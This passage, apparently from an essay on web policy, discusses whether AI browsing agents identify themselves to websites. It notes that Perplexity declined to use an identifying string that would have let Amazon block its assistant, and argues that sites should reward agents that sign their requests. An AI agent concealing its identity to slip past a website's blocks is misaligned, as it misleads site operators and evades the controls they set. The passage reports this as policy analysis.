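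Whether agents identify themselves depends partly on how websites treat the ones that do. The string that Perplexity declined to use would have made it easy for Amazon to block the Assistant. If websites use identification mainly to block agents, companies that make agents will have little reason to provide it, and signing schemes will attract mostly the agents that websites would have welcomed anyway. A website that wants to know which visitors are agents could offer those that sign their requests a faster connection or a page that is easier for a program to read. It could then keep its strictest limits for actions that would do damage whether a person or an agent took them.
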